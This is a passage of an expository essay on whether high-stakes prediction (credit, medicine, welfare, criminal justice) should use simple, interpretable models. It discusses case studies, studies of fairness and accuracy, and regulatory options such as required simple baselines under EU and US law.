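Models with the same AUROC can also differ in net benefit. In the leg-clot study described at the start, net benefit at the 2% threshold works out to about 0.17 for the regression and 0.15 for the neural network. The difference is equivalent to finding about 22 more clots per 1,000 patients with the regression.

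### What better predictions are worth to a bank

A bank has to hold capital to cover loan losses. Under the international Basel rules, it can base the amount on its own estimates of default risk if its supervisor approves. In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021) used these rules to estimate how much capital a more accurate model would save. They compared six kinds of model on nearly 75,000 loans from a major Spanish bank. XGBoost ranked borrowers better than logistic regression and was better calibrated, but more complex models such as deep networks did not necessarily improve on it. Using XGBoost instead of a lasso regression would have reduced the bank's required capital by 12.4% to 17%, depending on the type of loan.

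The saving comes from sorting loans more finely. Supervisors want each risk group to contain loans of similar risk and to differ clearly from the other groups. Alonso and Carbó started with 50 groups for each model and merged them until they met both conditions. The lasso regression ended with six groups and XGBoost with eight. The regression had given a disproportionate number of loans almost the same risk, about 1.5%, so it could not divide them further.

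Dividing a group saves capital because the required amount rises quickly at low risks and more slowly at higher ones. Suppose, as a simplified stand-in for the Basel formula, that a bank needs 4 × √(risk in percent) euros of capital for every €100 it lends. For a group with a risk of 1.5%, it needs €4.90. If a better model separates the group into two equal halves with risks of 0.5% and 2.5%, the bank needs €2.83 for the safer half and €6.32 for the riskier half. The average is €4.58, or 7% less, although the same number of borrowers will default.

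This large return on better predictions goes to the bank. Capital protects depositors and taxpayers when losses are worse than expected, so these groups gain only if the model's finer distinctions between loans remain accurate in a recession. Alonso and Carbó want supervisors to investigate the risks of such models thoroughly. They did not test an additive model, which might have separated the loans nearly as well and remained readable.

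### Gains that an average hides

AUROC gives every pair of people the same weight, so it can miss a large improvement among the few at highest risk. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people will have some outcome, and two models rank everyone identically except the 100 people both place at the top. Half of these 100 will have the outcome. One model ranks those 50 first, while the other orders the 100 at random.

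Only 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 9 million pairs are affected, and the random order still gets half of them right, so the AUROCs differ by about 0.0001. But if a programme has only 50 places, the better model fills all of them with people who will have the outcome, while the other fills only about 25 that way. The boosted trees' advantage over regression in the New York bail study was similarly concentrated in the riskiest 1% of defendants. A programme with few places should therefore compare models by how many of the people each would select for those places go on to have the outcome.

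### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Finding more people at risk is useful only if someone can help them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to predict who would finish high school on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on how they responded.

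*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using records of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked pupils by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the pupils it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These pupils had almost the same predicted risk, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the system may have had no effect.

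They then fitted two new models, one with all the data and one with only school and district data, such as average test scores and local income. Both were boosted trees, so comparing them tests whether individual data are needed, not whether a complex algorithm is. Wisconsin gave the high-risk label to about 11% of pupils. Among the 11% that each model rated riskiest, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the school and district model.

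Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If a programme raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates whether it serves pupils with a 61% chance or a 68% chance. The argument fails only for pupils already almost certain to graduate, and neither model selected many of them.

This depends on the programme raising every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Of 1,000 pupils selected by each model, 390 would fail to graduate on time under the full model and 320 under the school model. If the programme instead helped a fifth of those pupils graduate on time, it would add 78 graduates with the full model and 64 with the school model. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect varied between groups of pupils, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule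 this out.

Choosing schools also requires less personal data and allows measures, such as smaller classes, that can't be given to one pupil at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation rates. Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of pupils in the test data had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating but were not in the school model's high-risk group.

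The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same approach would work in a place like New York City.

### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with a limited budget can improve its predictions or help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options with a ratio:

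prediction-access ratio = gain from more places / gain from better predictions.

The agency should pay for more places if a dollar spent on them would increase the share of the neediest people it reaches by more than a dollar spent on better predictions would.

Suppose an employment office wants to reach the 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and it has places for 15% of jobseekers. Its model explains 15% of the variation in how long people stay unemployed (an R² of 0.15). If outcomes and errors are normally distributed, as in the mathematical part of the study, adding places for one more percent of jobseekers reaches another 1.6% of the target group, while raising R² by 0.01 reaches another 0.7%. The extra places reach about 2.4 times as many people in the target group, so they are the better investment unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much.

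The ratio is above 1 under most realistic conditions. Better predictions have the larger effect mainly when the existing model is almost useless, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency has about as many places as it needs.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested this on German records of 553,980 periods of unemployment. They used boosted trees to predict how long each would last, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year, the official definition of long-term unemployment. An office using the model would reach 28% of these long-term cases if it had places for 10% of jobseekers, and 56% if it had places for 25%. It would need places for about 40% to reach three quarters.

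A decision tree with at most four questions, which fits on a single sheet of paper, had an R² about 5% lower than the boosted trees. The share of the target group it reached was 1% to 8% lower, depending on the number of places. An office could make up for this by seeing a few more people, and could compare the cost of those interviews with the cost of building and maintaining the complex model.

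The boosted trees were better at distinguishing the longest periods of unemployment, so an office that can help only the most extreme cases has more reason to use the trees. The study also assumes that selecting the wrong person does no harm. That is reasonable when the office is offering advice, but not when a model is used to decide whom to jail or investigate.

### A model that learned that asthma is protective

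Test data can't reveal every serious mistake in a model. In the mid-1990s, American researchers built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in great danger.

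The neural networks had presumably learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

Testing on held-out cases would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. Correcting the model could lower its AUROC on those data. A slightly higher AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer if part of the difference may come from patterns like this one.

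Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with terms for some pairs of variables to data on 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor could see this effect on a graph and remove or redraw it. The graphs suggested similar problems with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. The graphs also showed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because every normal heart rate had been entered as 0.

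In this case the additive model is readable without being a simple rule or losing accuracy. Its 56 parts are too many to add up by hand but few enough for an expert to inspect. Models built with the same method are harder to check on larger problems. Caruana and colleagues' model for hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 parts, so an expert would look mainly at the most important ones.

Editing the graph does not fully solve the problem either. Setting the effect of asthma to zero removes a dangerous error, but no one can tell from the data how many patients with asthma would have died at home. A doctor has to judge that, and may also remove a surprising pattern that is real.

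### Errors in one person's score

Readable models also let people check individual scores. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the attempt to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, discusses Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner. A parole board turned him down despite his excellent record in prison. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he could not show how much it had affected his score because the formula was secret.

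The same study found people in the Broward County data who had long criminal records but low COMPAS scores for violence. Data-entry errors may explain some of these scores, but outsiders can't tell without the formula.

This is primarily an argument against proprietary models. If the company published its formula, anyone could correct an answer and recalculate the score, even if the formula were long. But errors are also easier to find in a short rule because it has fewer inputs. A defendant's lawyer can check an age and a number of missed court dates in a minute, while the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 answers to check.

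### Do people notice when a readable model is wrong?

In the pneumonia project, experts had time to study the model before anyone used it. People who use a model for one case after another may not benefit in the same way. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

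The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw a version with two variables and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Every version gave the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

People who saw the two-variable model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box followed theirs. This mattered because, on ordinary apartments, the model's own predictions were more accurate than the participants' adjusted ones.

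Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment tested whether the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual apartment. Again, participants who saw the weights corrected the model's mistake less when they got no warning. When a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

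The participants were members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, so doctors or judges might behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a readable model will make its users more alert. Warning users about unusual cases, or requiring them to record their own estimate first, may do more.

Readable weights could still help an auditor look for cases where a model is likely to fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were able to design the misleading apartment because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms.

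### Can a simpler score be less fair?

Simplifying a score can make it both less accurate and less fair to a disadvantaged group, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. Yet people often expect simple models to be fairer because they are easier to check.

In an invented example, a college has 50 places and 200 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Each applicant's chance of finishing the degree depends only on their grades and the quality of their essay.

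| Grades | Essay | Chance of finishing | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| High | Weak | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Strong | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Weak | 20% | 10 | 50 |

For simplicity, the college ignores the essays and draws lots among the 100 applicants with high grades. The next table compares this rule with three others that also break ties by lot.

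| Rule | Admitted students who finish | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75% | 15 |
| Grades and group | 77% | 0 |
| Grades, but disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays go first | 77% | 19 |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 90% | 10 |

Ignoring the essays gives the college a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with high grades, 77% of the advantaged group would finish, compared with 70% of the disadvantaged group, because fewer disadvantaged applicants wrote a strong essay. A college that cares only about completion would therefore fill all its places from the advantaged group. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions.

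The third rule is better than grades alone on both counts. It reads the essays of disadvantaged applicants and admits the ten best first, so more students finish and more of them are disadvantaged. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple score of this kind can be improved in a similar way, if certain assumptions hold:

- Group membership makes no difference to the outcome once all the other facts are known.
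- The better the applicants' qualifications, the larger the advantaged group's share of them.
- The simple score puts applicants into categories and gives each category its true average. No two categories have the same average by coincidence.
- The improved rule may use group membership.

The categories can come from a small decision tree or from dropping variables. A more general version of the proof also covers point scores that ignore group membership, as long as each total is assigned the true average for the people who have it.

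The last assumption is the most restrictive in practice, because the law often forbids using characteristics such as race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the disadvantage may instead relate to region or schooling, which colleges and employers are often allowed to consider. They also argue that lawmakers should know the downsides of such bans.

The theorem does not show that the most accurate model is the fairest. In the example, reading everyone's essay raises completion to 90% but admits only 10 disadvantaged students, fewer than the simple rule does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. An organisation that replaces a simple rule with boosted trees could therefore end up with a less equal result, even though some other complex rule would have improved both accuracy and equality.

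The proof also does not show how large the improvement is. If a simple rule selects almost as well as a model with all the facts, group membership can't add much accuracy, so the incentive to use it is small. But acting on even a small incentive can do a lot of harm. In the example, using group membership raises the college's completion rate by two percentage points, and the disadvantaged applicants lose all 15 of their places.

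### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair and readable model, Smart Check, to help staff decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people with biased fraud algorithms, and the city wanted to avoid repeating this, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*. The city hoped the model would spare people unnecessary investigations, and it promised to show which data had led to each flag.

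According to an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model. This made it transparent, but it was not a simple rule. When it flagged applicants, investigators could ask for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. A false alarm could therefore be very stressful, even though a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

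Amsterdam revised the model after it produced biased results in testing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that when the city tried the revised model on real applications in 2023, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. A blog post, *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, reports that the early version was biased against migrants and men, and the later one against Dutch nationals and women. The pilot was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them.

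A readable formula was not enough to predict which applicants Smart Check would wrongly flag. That depends on how the variables are distributed among the people who apply, and on whether the past cases used for training were judged fairly. The city had to run the model on applications and compare the results for different groups, which it could have done just as well with an opaque model. The pilot did not include an opaque model, so it does not show that one would have done better.

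## Should a simple baseline be required before high-stakes deployment?

A company that sells a complex risk model can usually choose what to compare it with, or skip the comparison. Lawmakers could change this with one of four rules, ranging from mild to strict.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | When an opaque model is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Test a simple rule and a larger transparent model on the same cases, and publish the results | Always |
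| Justification | Also explain what the extra complexity gains, and for whom | If the regulator or buyer accepts the explanation |
| Margin | Also show a lead larger than a margin set in advance | Only with such a lead |
| Transparency | Use a model that people can read in full | Never |

Rudin made two proposals of this kind in her 2019 essay on black boxes. The stricter one is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well. This is the margin rule with a margin of zero. Under it, selling an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists could count as a form of false advertising. Under the weaker proposal, which is the reporting rule, organisations that introduce opaque models would be "mandated to report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods". Rudin thinks this might have a similar effect,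 because developers would have to try interpretable methods and would risk criticism if they did so carelessly. She also concedes that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could keep companies out of fields where machine learning would help people.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) comes closer to the transparency rule. It argues against black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and expresses doubt that they ever are. In 2026, according to the keynote report *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin still argued for the more limited position that there is no justification for choosing a black box by default when a readable model does just as well.

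None of these rules would require a model short enough to fit on a card. Rudin wants "interpretable" defined broadly and differently for each field, so a long additive model could qualify. Additive models have generally come closer to the performance of boosted trees than short predictive rules have, so a margin rule would probably replace most opaque models with large transparent ones.

The rules also apply only before launch. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from a private company's model. Rudin reports that the model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and that the government's free index would have given a reliable result. A comparison on ordinary days might have missed this failure. If Google had kept the public index running alongside the model, it could have noticed the disagreement on the first smoky day.

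### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the European Union's main AI law, lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation. Under the Commission's *Annex IV*, this must cover their main design choices and the reasons for them, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and why their measures of accuracy are appropriate. It does not have to include a comparison with a simpler model, so a lender could write that it chose boosted trees for their accuracy without ever having fitted a regression. This is a weak form of the justification rule because it does not require the numbers needed to judge the justification.

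These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts creditworthiness checks among the Annex III uses and medical devices among the regulated products.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launches an opaque score in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without producing this documentation.

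The delay is partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The others could still include a baseline test. The law presumes that companies following a harmonised standard comply with the duties it covers, so a paragraph requiring the test in a standard on accuracy could have almost the same effect as a reporting rule.

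The Act may also reward simplicity by excluding some simple models altogether. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes official guidance that excludes systems used to speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives another excluded example, a program that estimates future stock prices from an average. But *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that a logistic regression used to decide who gets welfare benefits is still covered by the Act.

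If ICCL is wrong, a lender could avoid all the high-risk duties by using a scorecard. That would be a strong but badly designed incentive to use simple models, since an unfair scorecard would avoid the same checks.

The Act bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit an offence. The ban applies to two-line rules as well as neural networks.

### The right to an explanation

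European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In a February 2025 ruling on a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what people can ask for. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes how a phone company refused to extend a woman's contract because her score was supposedly too low for a payment of €10 a month. When she asked the agency for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent credit.

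The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedures and principles behind her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that the agency could show her how different data would have changed her score. Trade secrets do not give the agency an absolute right to refuse. It may have to show the disputed information to a court, which decides what the consumer can see.

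Neither ruling requires a baseline or a readable model. Rudin had criticised European law on this point before the rulings, because an explanation of an opaque model often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the two models agree for 90% of people, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%.

The court's suggestion avoids that problem, because the agency can change one fact and run the real model again. But the agency still chooses which changes to show, and Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a company can pick the examples that make its model look best, which consumers would struggle to notice. They propose a neutral body with access to the model. They also criticise the court for denying consumers the formula, since an expert could have checked it for them.

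With a short public score, a consumer can work out every such change without help, so the rulings indirectly favor simple rules. SCHUFA describes its switch to twelve criteria as voluntary, but Huertas reports that commentators think the rulings made greater transparency effectively unavoidable. A right to an explanation may therefore have helped produce one of the world's most widely used simple rules, although no law required a baseline. The points still explain only part of a refusal, because the lender also sets the minimum score it will accept.

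Germany's Federal Court of Justice narrowed the right somewhat on 21 October 2026. Four people had sued SCHUFA over letters it sent them in 2023. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the letters gave the recipients their scores, the estimated probabilities that they would meet their obligations, and the types of data used. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to provide more information.

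According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the federal court set those judgments aside because an agency has a duty to explain a score only if the score was decisive for something serious, such as a refused contract. Consumers have to prove this, but they can do so fairly easily. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down soon afterwards, the courts will presume that the score was the reason. Where the duty does exist, the 2023 letters did not meet it.

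The federal court did not decide how detailed an explanation must be. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court in Dresden must rehear all four cases. The Dresden court's answer will matter most for agencies with long or secret formulas.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains another right to an explanation. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, says the right also covers decisions in which a person has the final say and applies from 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which does not apply until December 2027, so people probably can't use it before then.

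### Rules in the United States

American requirements are spread across several agencies and states. The table describes each text as of the date given, and later amendments may differ.

| Rule | What it requires | Baseline | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (since the 1970s) | A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons, or tell applicants they can ask for them | No | Some reward |
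| Federal bank guidance on model risk (2011) | Banks should test their models independently and compare them with alternatives | Closest to one, but the alternative need not be simpler | Some reward |
| 21st Century Cures Act, on medical software (2016) | Some decision software escapes regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis of its advice | No | Strong reward |
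| White House memorandum on high-impact AI in federal agencies (April 2025) | Agencies must test systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight | No | Little or none |
| Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools (2019) | Developers must open their data and documents to public inspection and can't claim trade secrets | No | Required, in the sense of disclosure |

The bank guidance comes closest to a baseline requirement, but a bank could satisfy it by comparing boosted trees with a neural network, without testing a simple rule. The guidance also applies only to supervised banks, not to all lenders.

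The exemption for medical software is the clearest reward for a readable model, because a doctor can review a point score that shows each item much more easily than a deep network. But software that analyses medical images does not qualify, however readable it is. Developers of such software often obtain clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. This route requires a comparison, but the older product may be just as opaque.

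Idaho's law requires models to be open but doesn't require them to be simple, so a developer could comply by publishing a neural network with millions of weights. Such a law would still have let the New York prisoner find out how much the wrong answer had changed his COMPAS score.

### Baselines built to lose

A company that has to report a baseline has a reason to build a weak one. It could fit straight lines where the data need curves, or choose an outdated bedside score. Rudin responds that careless work would attract criticism, but critics can show that a baseline was weak only by building a better one on the same data, and hospital and bank records are usually confidential.

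Stricter rules make this problem worse. Under a reporting rule, a strong baseline causes the company some embarrassment and perhaps loses it some customers, but under a margin rule it prevents the company from selling its product.

The best remedy is to have someone else build the baseline. A regulator could keep a set of test cases secret, accept readable models from anyone for 60 days, and use the best one in the comparison. The FICO challenge worked partly like this and produced a transparent model that the organisers had not expected. Someone would have to pay for the work, since nobody can charge much for a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying the creators of readable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public.

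### An arbitrary margin

Any cut-off will separate some nearly identical models. But without one, the developer sees the results before deciding how large a lead is worthwhile. Even "the same level of performance" needs a margin, because two models almost never get exactly the same score.

It makes more sense to set the margin by which a complex model must beat the baseline in the units of the decision than in AUROC. For example, a hospital could require the model to detect at least one more deterioration per 1,000 stays than the baseline, with the same number of alerts. This would also avoid rejecting complex models whose advantage is concentrated among the people at highest risk, which AUROC barely reflects.

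Who has to prove the case matters just as much. Suppose the margin is 0.01 AUROC and a test puts the complex model ahead by 0.012, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.022. A seller who has to prove that the lead exceeds the margin fails, because the lead could be as small as 0.002. A critic who has to prove that the lead is within the margin also fails, because it could be as large as 0.022. Rudin places the burden on the seller, which gives the seller a reason to run a larger test. If the burden were on the critic, the seller would benefit from running a small, inconclusive test.

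### Delay

Comparing a complex model with a simple baseline takes time, and if the complex model is better, people may be harmed by the delay. Suppose a new alert would save ten lives a year across a group of hospitals. Three extra weeks of testing would result in about 0.6 more deaths on average.

Reporting a simple baseline need not delay deployment much. Most of the work goes into defining the outcome, cleaning the records and setting aside patients for testing, which the developer has to do for the complex model anyway. The developer can run a regression or a point score on the same data while other tests are under way.

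Rudin acknowledges that building a good readable model may require a lot of computing and expert knowledge, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. She replies that when the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

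The objection is much stronger against a transparency rule, which would permanently keep out a better opaque model. A margin rule could reduce the harm by allowing temporary approval. A hospital could immediately start using a model that clearly beats its current score, as long as someone tests a properly fitted readable model within a year.

### Gaming

People can adjust their behaviour to a published score. Rudin argues that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. This argument holds for unpaid debts, because someone who settles a debt to gain points no longer owes it. It is weaker for facts that predict repayment without causing it. For example, a person might keep an unused credit card for years to gain SCHUFA points without becoming more reliable.

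However, this objection applies only to publishing the formula. A developer can report a baseline's accuracy without publishing its point values, and a regulator can check the formula confidentially. The people being scored often can't change the inputs anyway, as with a defendant's age or a patient's breathing rate.

### Images and open-ended advice

A developer can compare a neural network that analyzes mammograms with something simpler that predicts the same outcome, such as a questionnaire or the category a radiologist assigned. A rule that required the simple model to use the same input would be impossible to follow, because a point score can't take an image as input.

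Another useful baseline for image models is a regression that uses no medical information, only the machine type, the hospital and the time of day. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can predict disease. This baseline would show how much of a network's accuracy could come from such clues. If the regression is nearly as accurate as the network, the network may have learned little about the body.

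Open-ended advice is harder to compare with a simple baseline. A developer of a medical chatbot can pick out one decision, such as whether to send someone to an emergency department, and compare the chatbot with the checklist a telephone nurse would use. For the rest of the conversation, there may be no simple baseline, and without one a margin rule cannot be applied. The developer could test whether people do better with the chatbot than with a leaflet or a search engine, but that test against ordinary practice would not show whether a simpler model would have been enough.

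### Simple and unjust

According to Rudin, the Burgess model of 1928, one of the oldest scoring systems in criminal justice, penalized people for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". It was unjust even though anyone could see how it worked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplifying a score can itself create a reason to discriminate.

Rudin replies that people can find and debate unfairness more easily in a readable model. This is true of the Burgess model, whose labels would be indefensible today, but Amsterdam's readable welfare model produced biases that only testing revealed. A baseline rule should therefore require both the simple and the complex model's error rates for each affected group. A margin rule also needs an exception for a complex model that is no more accurate overall but makes fewer mistakes about a disadvantaged group. Without it, the rule could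 force a lender or hospital to adopt the less fair of two equally accurate models.

### A hospital deterioration alert

A company that wants to sell a patient-deterioration alert based on boosted trees would file results for patients from after the training period, at hospitals not used for training. The results would include the number of alerts, the share of deteriorations caught and how early each warning came. Suppose the company reports the following AUROCs, which are invented for illustration.

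| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NEWS, as nurses use it now | 0.83 |
| Point score fitted to the same records, with age and laboratory results | 0.865 |
| Additive model | 0.888 |
| Boosted trees | 0.895 |

If NEWS is the only baseline, the trees score 0.065 higher and pass any reasonable margin rule. If the fitted models are also baselines, the additive model is only 0.007 behind the trees, so with a margin of 0.01 the hospital would have to use it instead. The hospital would keep nearly all of the improvement over NEWS and could inspect every curve. The fitted point score is 0.03 behind the trees, too far to replace them under the same rule, though a small hospital without the necessary software might still prefer it.

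A reporting rule might have the same effect without forcing the choice, because a hospital that sees all four rows can choose the additive model itself. This works only if the rule specifies a fitted baseline. A filing with just the first and last rows would make boosted trees look necessary, even though most of the gain comes from using more information.

### A consumer loan score

A lender wants to replace its scorecard with boosted trees that also use data from applicants' bank accounts. It should file results for a scorecard and for boosted trees, each with and without the bank-account data. The AUROCs below are again invented.

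| Information | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| Credit report and bank account | 0.745 | 0.757 |

Of the gain from 0.700 to 0.757, the new data alone add 0.045, and the trees add only 0.012 when both models have the same information. The lender's sales presentation would probably show only the total gain. A required margin of 0.01 would let the lender use the trees if its test is large enough to prove the lead, while a margin of 0.03 would require the scorecard.

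A justification rule may suit this case better, because the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. The lender can show that more accurate scores reduce its losses or the capital it has to hold. Some safe applicants would benefit too, if the trees classify them correctly and the scorecard does not. Others would get a refusal that is harder to understand and challenge. A regulator can weigh these effects only if the lender reports how many applicants would get different decisions from the two models, and which model's predictions for those applicants were correct more often.

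A lender in Europe also has a practical reason to choose the scorecard. Any applicant it refuses may ask for an explanation, and a scorecard makes that explanation easy to produce and check.

### A mammogram reader

The developer of a network that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms would file results for a regression on ordinary risk factors, the category assigned by the radiologist, a regression on equipment and hospital, and the most interpretable image model available. The developer would report how many cancers were found and how many women were recalled unnecessarily, separately for each type of mammography machine.

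In the Dutch hospital study, the radiologist's category matched the one-exam network for the first year, so a carelessly written margin rule would reject the network. But the category requires a radiologist to read the images, and a network that does equally well could still be valuable in a country with too few radiologists. A margin rule should therefore apply only to baselines that need no more expert work than the model they would replace.

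AsymMirai is the most readable image model described so far. According to the keynote report, it performed "nearly as well" as Mirai, but its gap of 0.05 for one-year risk exceeds a margin of 0.03, so a margin rule would leave Mirai in use. Only the transparency rule would remove Mirai, and it would also exclude AsymMirai, because nobody can interpret the numbers that AsymMirai compares. Screening programmes would then have to go back to questionnaires and radiologists' categories, and would lose whatever the images could add.
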